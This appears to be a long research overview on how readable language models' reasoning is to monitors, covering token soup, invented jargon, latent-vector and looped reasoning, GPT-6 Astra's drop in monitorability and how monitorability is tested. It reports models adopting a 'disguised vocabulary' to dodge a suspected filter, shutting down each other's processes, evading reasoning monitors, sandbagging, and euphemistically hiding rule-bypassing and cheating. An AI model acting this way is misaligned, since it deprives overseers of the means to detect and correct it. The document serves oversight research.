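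According to nostalgebraist, R1 is easy to set up wrongly, and it then lapses into "token soup", a jumble of words that look almost randomly chosen. The jumble can appear in final answers as well as in reasoning. R1's reasoning was more readable when hosted by Novita than by Targon. Both hosts seem to have run it at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, which were hard for both versions, Targon's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%.

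Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't back some of its claims with good evidence. Another reader of the rerun reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 result. Other readers had also told Jose that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose thinks the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, but isn't confident. R1's poor place in the comparison is therefore probably an artefact. R1-Zero's may be too, although DeepSeek itself had reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

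Jose noted that unreadable reasoning can still help a model reach an answer, even if it is worse than the best readable reasoning. This matters for monitoring because a monitor has a problem whenever the model can make more use of a text than the monitor can, even if the model could have written something clearer. The rerun shows that R1 didn't need the garbled text to do well, but the text may still have helped it.

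With R1 mostly discounted as an example, o3 looks more like an exception. nostalgebraist read reasoning traces from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of those models are more capable. This is an informal judgement, but anyone can check it for the open models.

### Claude's card puzzle

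In 2026 Anthropic began to report denser reasoning in Claude, which had until then been the usual example of a readable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable model that June, describes its reasoning as somewhat harder to interpret than that of earlier models, mostly because of jargon and telegraphic sentences. Rare passages are almost completely illegible. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of the problem. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic as reporting some increase in illegible thinking, which was generally compressed and hard to follow but not fully inscrutable.

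The most extreme case appeared during the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across that training, and researchers read many of the summaries and some of the transcripts. In a few tasks that required very long reasoning, the model had started to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. This was worst in a card puzzle, where, near the end of training, the model started out in readable language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of its long attempts. Anthropic prints a long passage from one of these attempts, in which hyphens and arrows join almost every word to the next, skull emojis mark dead ends, and the model breaks off to swear in German.

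A reader who knows card games can work out a good deal of this, though it looks like an alien language at first. The puzzle appears to be a relative of FreeCell, a solitaire game with a few spare cells that each hold one card. "K♣→t2" would then mean moving the king of clubs to the second column, and a "celled" card would be one in a spare cell. At one point the model lists three cards, writes "FULL" and concludes that "chunk-cap" is 1. In FreeCell, a player with no empty cells or columns can move only one card at a time, so the conclusion follows if a "chunk" is a run of cards that moves together. The model's private words seem to stand for things that players of such games already think about.

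Mythos 5 usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. That makes the end of its reasoning easier to read, but a monitor looking for where a plan formed would still have to read the middle. Despite its dense reasoning, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task under observation.

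Anthropic also reports one episode in which the model changed its wording on purpose. Several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a folder while working on maths problems, and they began to shut down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting down the processes, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Unlike the jargon in the card puzzle, this vocabulary was meant to avoid a monitor.

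Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning. A model with this ability could write legible reasoning that omits what a monitor needs to see. Anthropic takes the ability, together with the model's skill at covert side tasks, as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring.

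### What the strange text might be doing

People who have studied these traces disagree about whether the strange parts help the model reason. The main explanations make different predictions, and several could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A working private code | Replacing the odd words with others makes answers worse, and each word has a stable use that a reader can learn from examples |
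| Extra computing time | Deleting the odd text makes answers worse, but replacing it with filler of the same length doesn't |
| A leftover habit | Deleting the odd text makes no difference |
| Shorthand that lacks context | A reader who has the task and the earlier reasoning can expand the text correctly |
| A side effect of safety training | The odd text is rare in snapshots from before safety training and common afterwards |
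| A fault in the host's software | The odd text disappears on another host, and the answers get better |

A leftover habit is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts. If a model writes "overshadow" in an attempt that succeeds for other reasons, training makes the word more probable along with the rest of the attempt. The second explanation is a variant in which even a meaningless word helps, because it gives the model another forward pass. Jose leaned towards an explanation of this kind before finishing the paper, and expected that deleting the words would reduce performance slightly. However, deletion is an imperfect test because it leaves the model with a text unlike any it would have written, which alone might lower its accuracy.

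There is good evidence of shorthand in the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. DeepSeek trained it with a penalty for length and a reward for staying in one language, which together might encourage a compressed code. When a LessWrong contributor gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces and began to abbreviate the animals' names as its reasoning went on. But the abbreviations often saved no tokens. For example, "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

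The contributor concluded that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes. Its occasional Chinese supports this. In one trace, an open model wrote a phrase meaning "also don't know" but replaced the last character with another that is pronounced the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it had presumably learned the mistake from human text. Imitation doesn't explain "disclaim disclaim synergy", however, which doesn't resemble notes people write.

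Safety training may well have caused that kind of text. A researcher on the o3 study later reported that the constant repetition of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" came almost entirely from the safety training OpenAI applied after the reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. This training seems to have made the text worse, which surprised both sides of the debate. In one trace from an OpenAI model, a fourteen-word phrase repeats fourteen times before the reasoning moves on, and it's hard to see what information the repetition could convey.

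Safety training can't fully explain the unusual language, since "watchers" and "scoreboard" acquired their new uses before it began. One person compared o3's reasoning from that earlier stage to phone notes written in a shorthand developed over years, which nobody else could read. Such a shorthand is less exotic than a new language, but it poses the same problem for a monitor that can't read it.

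The strange text probably has several causes. The best evidence that some of it works as a code is the consistent use of words like "scoreboard", which people have decoded. For the passages nobody can decode, the evidence points more towards habit, loops and faulty servers. However, no published experiment has replaced o3's odd words one at a time to see which ones the model relies on.

### Whether readable reasoning needs help

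A related dispute is over whether a model's reasoning stays readable if nobody tries to keep it so. One view is that competent training normally produces legible English, and that o3 was trained badly. The argument is that people are rarely tempted to invent a new language for a problem that isn't about language. When they need more precision, they add notation to the language they already have, as the inventors of calculus did. The other view is that when nobody else needs to understand a language, it drifts without anyone deliberately changing it.

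Claude used to be strong evidence for the first view, but the objection is that Anthropic trained it to reason readably. The company says it trained the reasoning of its earlier models directly and stopped only with Claude 4.5. Later models still imitated traces from the earlier ones before starting reinforcement learning, and the accidental grading of their reasoning may have added to the pressure to keep it readable. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one contributor noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning Anthropic showed without a summary, was much more readable than OpenAI's o1, and thought it plausible that no other company fine-tuned its models on such legible reasoning. If this is right, Claude shows that developers can keep reasoning readable, but provides little evidence about what happens when they don't try.

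nostalgebraist replied that a readable starting point might be enough by itself, because a model that starts with clear reasoning could stay close to it even if the reward ignores the wording. The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests this would often happen. Training on the reasoning also doesn't reliably make it legible, given how o3 turned out. And if every readable model can be explained by training that outsiders can't see, no readable model could count against the theory.

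That last point seems fair, but near the end of training, Mythos 5 began the card puzzle in plain language and lost it during long attempts. A readable start evidently doesn't keep a model's reasoning readable on every task. The failure was confined to a few kinds of task, though, and Mythos 5 still had a normal style to return to, unlike a model that had abandoned English altogether. An instance of Mythos Preview that reviewed Anthropic's assessment listed reasoning legibility among the areas where Mythos 5 had become worse. It added that Anthropic had expected some of these regressions as a result of other improvements to the model, but it didn't say which regressions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had stopped doing something that used to keep the reasoning clear. It would help if a company trained two copies of a model from the same readable start, put pressure on the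 reasoning of only one, and published traces from both.

### New words, mostly for familiar things

Nearly all the cases that people have been able to interpret are language drift, in which a model uses new words for familiar concepts. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" refer to the ordinary ideas of oversight and grading. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning could often stand in for English ones. The card puzzle seems to be about columns, spare cells and the order of moves. None of these models has been observed using a new concept, such as electric charge in the lightning example.

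The closest thing to a new concept is the way OpenAI's models use "Redwood". METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly named other organisations, such as Redwood Research, as the testers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they examined closely, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It used the word in various ways, generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment, and English has no single word for that group of things. The model may have formed a category of its own, or it may just be using a name loosely, as people do when they call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it draws the same conclusions about everything it calls "Redwood". Even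 if it does, a monitor could learn the new meaning from a sentence of explanation.

This evidence is limited because people can recognise a case as language drift only once they have worked out what the words mean, which is most likely when the idea behind them is familiar. A word for a concept with no human counterpart would look like "marinade", which recurs and seems to matter but which no one has been able to interpret. "Marinade" is much more likely to be a verbal tic or a synonym for something ordinary, but the published fragments are too short to rule out such a concept.

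## Models that do more of their reasoning without text

A model can also leave human language by not writing its reasoning down, which leaves a monitor without even odd words such as "marinade" to study. Researchers have built models that pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next, and models that repeat part of their computation before each word. A model of the usual design can also reason without text if it becomes good enough to solve in a single pass what earlier models had to work out in writing. This ability, called no-CoT capability, rose sharply in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

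### Passing on a vector instead of a word

When a language model reasons in text, it uses the vector from its top layer only to choose the next token. Later passes receive the token but not the vector. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which passes the vector on for part of the reasoning. After the question, a marker switches the model into a latent mode, in which it skips choosing a token and uses the vector as its next input. After a set number of vectors, a second marker switches the model back to writing text.

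The model learns this from written reasoning. Suppose a training example asks how many pens a shop has left if it starts with four boxes of six and sells nine. The written steps are "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 9 = 15". The training goes in stages:

1. The model learns to write both steps and the answer.
2. Two vectors replace the first step. The model still has to write the second step and the answer.
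3. Four vectors replace both steps, and the model writes only the answer.

Training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict what comes next, but they don't have to encode the deleted words.

Coconut is presumably one of the late-2024 discoveries that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind when they wrote Sable as reasoning in vectors. Coconut's results are less clear-cut than their story suggests. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with many dead ends.

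| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a meaningless token in place of each vector | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning, but so did models that went through the same training stages without any vectors. Most of that advantage must come from the training schedule. On GSM8K, the vectors clearly helped, but written reasoning was still better. Coconut also needed the written examples. When Hao and colleagues trained a model with vectors from the start, it got 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model that didn't reason at all.

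A monitor that reads only text sees the question, a gap and the answer. A monitor with access to the model's internals can run each vector through the step that normally chooses a token and see which words come out. In a maths problem, the first vector often decoded to a possible intermediate result, such as the 24 in the pens example. A monitor could also interrupt the model after a few vectors and make it continue in words.

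Hao and colleagues did this with ProsQA, and one of their examples shows how such a reading could mislead. The puzzle used invented words for categories, and the model had to find a path from "Alex" to the right one. After one vector, the most likely next step was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". The first vector had represented several possible paths at once, which a single written word can't do, so a monitor that took the top word at each point would have wrongly reported that the model followed one path and then jumped to another.

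It's also unclear how long this kind of decoding would keep working. GPT-2's vectors replaced short steps that people had written, so it makes sense that they resembled words. Training a model for much longer on rewards alone would do less to preserve that resemblance. So far, Coconut has been used only on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, from February 2026, reproduced it on models of up to 4 billion parameters. One obstacle to scaling it up is that training can process a whole written text in parallel but has to compute Coconut's vectors one after another.

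### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the words and adds hidden work before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, called Huginn. For a text x, it computes

e = P(x), then sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, then p = C(sᵣ).

P is a block of two layers that turns the text into vectors e. R is a block of four layers that takes e and the current state s and computes a new state. R runs r times, and s starts as random numbers. C is a block of two layers that turns the last state into a probability p for each possible next token. Huginn has only eight layers, but with 32 loops a calculation goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the model could later run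 with fewer or more.

Huginn solved 42% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops and none with one loop, but it was writing out its reasoning in both cases, so the loops improved the written reasoning rather than replacing it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for hidden steps by telling Huginn not to write any reasoning and decoding its state after each loop. The paper found little evidence of a structured chain of thought, and Huginn did much worse on GSM8K than when it could write out its reasoning. The paper doesn't rule out hidden reasoning that its tools missed.

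Recurrent depth is therefore less of a problem for a monitor than Coconut. Huginn still produces text, and a long enough calculation still has to go through that text because the model normally starts each new token from a fresh random state. But more computation can happen between two tokens. Choosing one token from Huginn's vocabulary of 65,536 passes on at most 16 bits, while the state that goes from loop to loop consists of 5,280 numbers for every token of the text.

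A probe could read that state after each loop and measure how quickly it settles. Geiping and colleagues found that this speed differs a lot from word to word. When they gave Huginn an unsafe question, the state settled especially slowly at the key part of the question. A monitor could use this measurement to find where the model is working hardest, but not what it is concluding.

They also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one, which saved a loop or two per token. This change would matter a great deal for monitoring because it lets the model carry hidden reasoning from token to token, so the text would no longer be the only way to continue a long calculation.

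Developers have commercial reasons to use loops. A looped model can perform better without more parameters, and Fortune (2026) describes the technique as a way to reduce the computing power each prompt requires. But training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model of 32 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop makes the model slower and, in standard software, increases the memory it needs. These drawbacks give developers some reason to stop at a few loops, whatever they think about safety.

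### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. According to Fortune, only part of the architecture used recurrent depth. Tech Brew wrote that Ryan Greenblatt warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning.

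Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so a model with at most twice its depth should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same statement.

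If the figure is right, Astra is far from Sable and from the thousandfold increase in serial depth in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example. But Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, the step from Sol to Astra could be larger than a factor of two. Depth also sets only an upper limit on how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing, and a better-trained model can do more within that limit, so Astra has to be tested to find out what it can do.

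Some critics objected on principle. Hashim reports the view that no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because the first to do so makes it easier for the next. Before OpenAI had published any measurements, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Red Alert* (2026) that the technique might make monitoring "difficult or impossible".

### Shorter reasoning and more done in silence

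The measurements came with the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The tests and the scoring came from the same OpenAI suite that Xiong and colleagues drew on. In each test, Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor:

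- A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long.
- A monitor that saw everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths.
- A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but still much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

Most of the drop came from missing text. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and more of its chains were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of the same length.

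In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the patient. In coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "mildly euphemistic" and doesn't think it is necessarily deliberate. This is at least close to language drift, because the words are ordinary but a monitor learns less from them than it would from the same words in the reasoning of a model that describes its actions more openly.

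The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measured Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. A time horizon is roughly how long a problem can take before the model fails more than half the time. AISI and OpenAI both measured how well the models could control their chain of thought when a user told them to, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters.

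| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions followed, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

The first row shows a more than eightfold increase. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated it. If Astra had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, it could have remembered answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do far more tasks without reasoning, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. The increase is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

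An increase of that size is hard to explain by depth alone if depth grew as little as Pachocki's statement suggests. Either a little extra depth has a large effect, or Astra uses its depth much more effectively.

AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases. People could generally understand it, and AISI expected some of the phrases to make sense with the right context. So Astra shows a little of the drift seen in o3, but the larger change is in how much it writes.

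### Control over the chain of thought

The controllability scores matter because monitoring relies on the model not deliberately shaping its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were bad at shaping their own reasoning and that further training made them worse at it. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model than Sol, followed only 1.7% of the instructions about how to write its reasoning when that reasoning was as long as in the table. When a user told it to alternate capital and lowercase letters, it spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to obey and then didn't. Astra wrote its whole calculation in alternating case.

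In another example, the user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then gave the right answer. The question may have required only recalling a fact, with little reasoning. Even so, a reader can learn nothing from the text about how Astra reached its answer.

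OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use these abilities against monitors. When told to avoid detection, it was considerably better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage in most tests, though Astra sometimes got past the system OpenAI uses in practice. Deliberate underperformance was the hardest to catch, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant to give it. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that did this covertly. In one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning only that a monitor was reading it.

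However, Astra could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI chose maths problems that Astra could solve only with at least a thousand tokens of output, and asked it to solve them secretly while doing other work. A monitor with a full view always noticed. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning by steganography. Astra therefore seems able to hide only the reasoning it can do without writing. The no-CoT time horizon roughly measures how difficult a hidden plan could be, which is why a rise from about four minutes to thirty would matter.

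OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test (9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol). When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model that writes less of its reasoning can also treat a task as a possible test without writing that down, so the drop in monitorability weakens the evidence of good behaviour that OpenAI used to justify the release.

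Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". Such monitoring had been the company's main way of checking how its models' training carries over to new situations. Pachocki hopes to combine it with monitors that read the network's activations, and expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far people can trust their monitoring. OpenAI has started to build such a system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of models. The first layer is activation probes, which can work when there is no text to read. Language models and investigating agents come next, followed by people.

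### What made Astra harder to monitor

Critics first blamed the architecture, while OpenAI mostly points to general progress. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that nobody directly graded that reasoning to any significant extent. The control grew mainly during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had seen in earlier models, and was correlated with the rise in capability without a chain of thought. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the card.

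This answer is incomplete because the statement about architecture concerns a model's control over its written reasoning, while the original worry was that recurrent depth would reduce the model's need for written reasoning. A model could learn to control its text through training and become better at silent calculation through a change in design. The argument over the cause would then have no single answer.

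Some independent evidence supports OpenAI on the question of control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its chain of thought better than any other model available in October 2026. Nobody had noticed, because the test didn't exist when the model came out. High control therefore appeared at another company before Astra, and it doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to Astra's design.

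Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning is another possible cause, and Cheng quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reward could depend on the model's thoughts. Among the cases where the model cheated on its task, the share in which its reasoning didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

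That is good evidence that such pressure can keep a model from writing down what it is thinking. It doesn't show that Astra was under this pressure, since OpenAI says it avoided grading the reasoning directly. But Pachocki's essay describes how the pressure could return indirectly. When a model reasons while it talks to people, sends messages to other AIs and uses tools, developers have to supervise much of what it writes, and it gets harder to keep its private reasoning from affecting the reward. Pachocki gives this as one reason monitoring is getting weaker, along with better pretraining and models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning.

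In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) took the two abilities apart. It studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text generated by other models affect each of them:

| Ability | What can increase it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning without a chain of thought | Better prediction of text after pretraining; some changes in architecture |
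| Control over the chain of thought | Reinforcement learning; training on text that models have generated |

The critics were right that architecture can help a model reason silently, and OpenAI was right that better pretraining also helps. The finding about generated text fits Redwood Research's earlier warning that a model can learn unmonitorable reasoning by imitating another model. The study alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed in Astra's case.

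The two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that could do a calculation silently may still write it down, and Astra was nearly as easy to monitor as Sol in several tests when it reasoned at length. A model that can control its reasoning may never try to mislead anyone. The proxies would also miss language drift, because a model could come to write in a private code without getting better at working silently or following instructions about its style. OpenAI nonetheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

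### Better prediction and silent calculation

If that conclusion is right, a company could avoid recurrent depth altogether and still lose monitorability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes this argument from perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it) ).

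Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. draganover collected evidence that the lower a model's perplexity after pretraining, the more the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The correlation is strong, and architectural changes can add to the effect.

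Pretraining might improve a model's ability to reason without text because people often write down a result without the working. Suppose a model has to predict the number after "17 × 24 =". A model that can't multiply in one pass might give 408 a probability of 1%, while one that can might give it 99%, which reduces the loss on that token from 4.6 nats to almost zero. Human text contains a great many results like this, and pretraining rewards a model for working them out without writing the steps.

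A correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes better no-CoT capability, because larger models with more training data tend to improve in both respects. This makes little difference for monitoring if developers can't get one without the other. But it complicates the dispute over Astra, because loops can themselves reduce perplexity. Huginn, for example, predicted text better with more loops and the same parameters. A company could therefore truthfully say that its looped model's no-CoT capability was in line with its perplexity, even though the loops had contributed to that capability. A fairer test would compare a looped and an ordinary model that predict text equally well. If the looped model could do more without writing out its reasoning, the cause would be the loops or some other difference between the two models.

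Better pretraining is also a harder cause to address. The other causes Korbak and colleagues listed were choices that developers could in principle avoid, such as grading the reasoning text or adopting a new architecture. But predicting text more accurately is the basic aim of pretraining and makes models better at nearly everything, so a company that gave it up to prevent reasoning without text would also lose those other improvements.

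### What developers are asked to disclose

Outsiders can't study any of this without information from the companies. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability and to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote that paper. OpenAI published unusually detailed results on Astra, including unflattering ones, but it has said much less about the architecture. Readers of the system card can see that monitorability fell, but they can't judge whether the design contributed.

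Most proposals concern measurements rather than designs. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers agree on standard tests of monitorability and report the results when they release models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* goes further, recommending that developers give third parties access to the reasoning itself and disclose four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems from it, and how much access to it improves monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

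Language drift would show up in the naturalness indicator, which is why access to the original text matters. AISI found that even summaries of Astra's reasoning were often unavailable through the interface ordinary users have. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% were missing. A summary would probably hide the drift anyway by translating odd phrases into plain English.

draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, and says that OpenAI has already done so. This would be useful for spotting architectural effects. If a new model could do much more without writing than its perplexity predicted, outsiders would have a reason to ask what had changed, even if the company kept the design secret.

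The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more formal. Developers who sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what the report should mention, since it may affect how well safeguards work. The code also requests a summary of new architectures that substantially improve a model's efficiency or abilities. A regulator could therefore learn about a change like the one reported in Astra without the company having to reveal it to competitors.

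In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that gains in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The article appeared on the legal site Lawfare after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and agents from Anthropic and Google also attacked outside systems. After such an incident, investigators can usually establish from the logs what an agent did, but they may need its reasoning to tell a mistake from a plan. If the model did that reasoning without text, there may be no record of it to read.

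## Tests of whether monitors fail when the language changes

The monitors reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did worse mainly because they had less text to read. A monitor can also fail because it can't interpret the text it has. Testing for this second kind of failure requires reasoning whose language has really changed and evidence of what the model did from a source other than its reasoning, and few tests have both.

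### Knowing the right answer

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) introduced the set of tests that Xiong and colleagues borrowed from and that OpenAI later ran on Astra. The set has 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. OpenAI sorts the evaluations into three kinds, according to how the researchers know what the monitor should output.

- **Intervention.** Researchers change one thing in the task, as in Xiong and colleagues' tests with hints. If the answers shift, the monitor has to find evidence of the cause in the reasoning.
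- **Process.** Human experts pick problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve, and list them. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** A reliable check measures something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict what the check found.

Many of the properties are harmless, like the choice of theorem. OpenAI wanted some tests of harmless properties because a well-behaved model may misbehave too rarely for anyone to measure how well a monitor catches misbehavior.

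The score for all three kinds is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without the property that it doesn't flag. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean², the product of the two rates, is 0 because it catches no cheating. A monitor that flags everything also gets 0, and one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

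The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes tests easier to compare, but it also doesn't show how much work the monitor creates. The monitor that scored 0.81 would catch 9 of the 10 cheating runs and also flag 99 honest ones.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of failure that a low score alone can't distinguish. The relevant information may be missing from the reasoning, or it may be there in a form the monitor can't read. Only the second is a failure of language. Trying a better monitor can help tell them apart, because it might understand difficult text but can't recover what the model never wrote. OpenAI gave monitors more time to reason and found that they improved faster when they could see the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. The text therefore probably contained information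 that monitors with less time to reason had missed.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The main weakness was very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can tell when a model's reasoning is sycophantic.

OpenAI called most leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Its tests included o3 and GPT-5, the models that write "overshadow" and "marinade", so a few strange words evidently don't disable a monitor. This result is reassuring about those models overall, but it is weak evidence about their strangest traces, because an average over many tasks could stay high even if the monitor understood nothing in a few of them.

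OpenAI also tested whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. One concern, similar to language drift, was that random noise in the training updates might gradually make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

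In another experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, with pretraining budgets that differed by up to a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computing power when it ran and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax" and thinks developers may one day have to accept them. Each model came from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

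### A drop that came from noise

Late in one of its large training runs, OpenAI saw a score fall in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to a statistical fault, though a falling score might look like the first sign that a model's language is becoming too hard for its monitor to follow.

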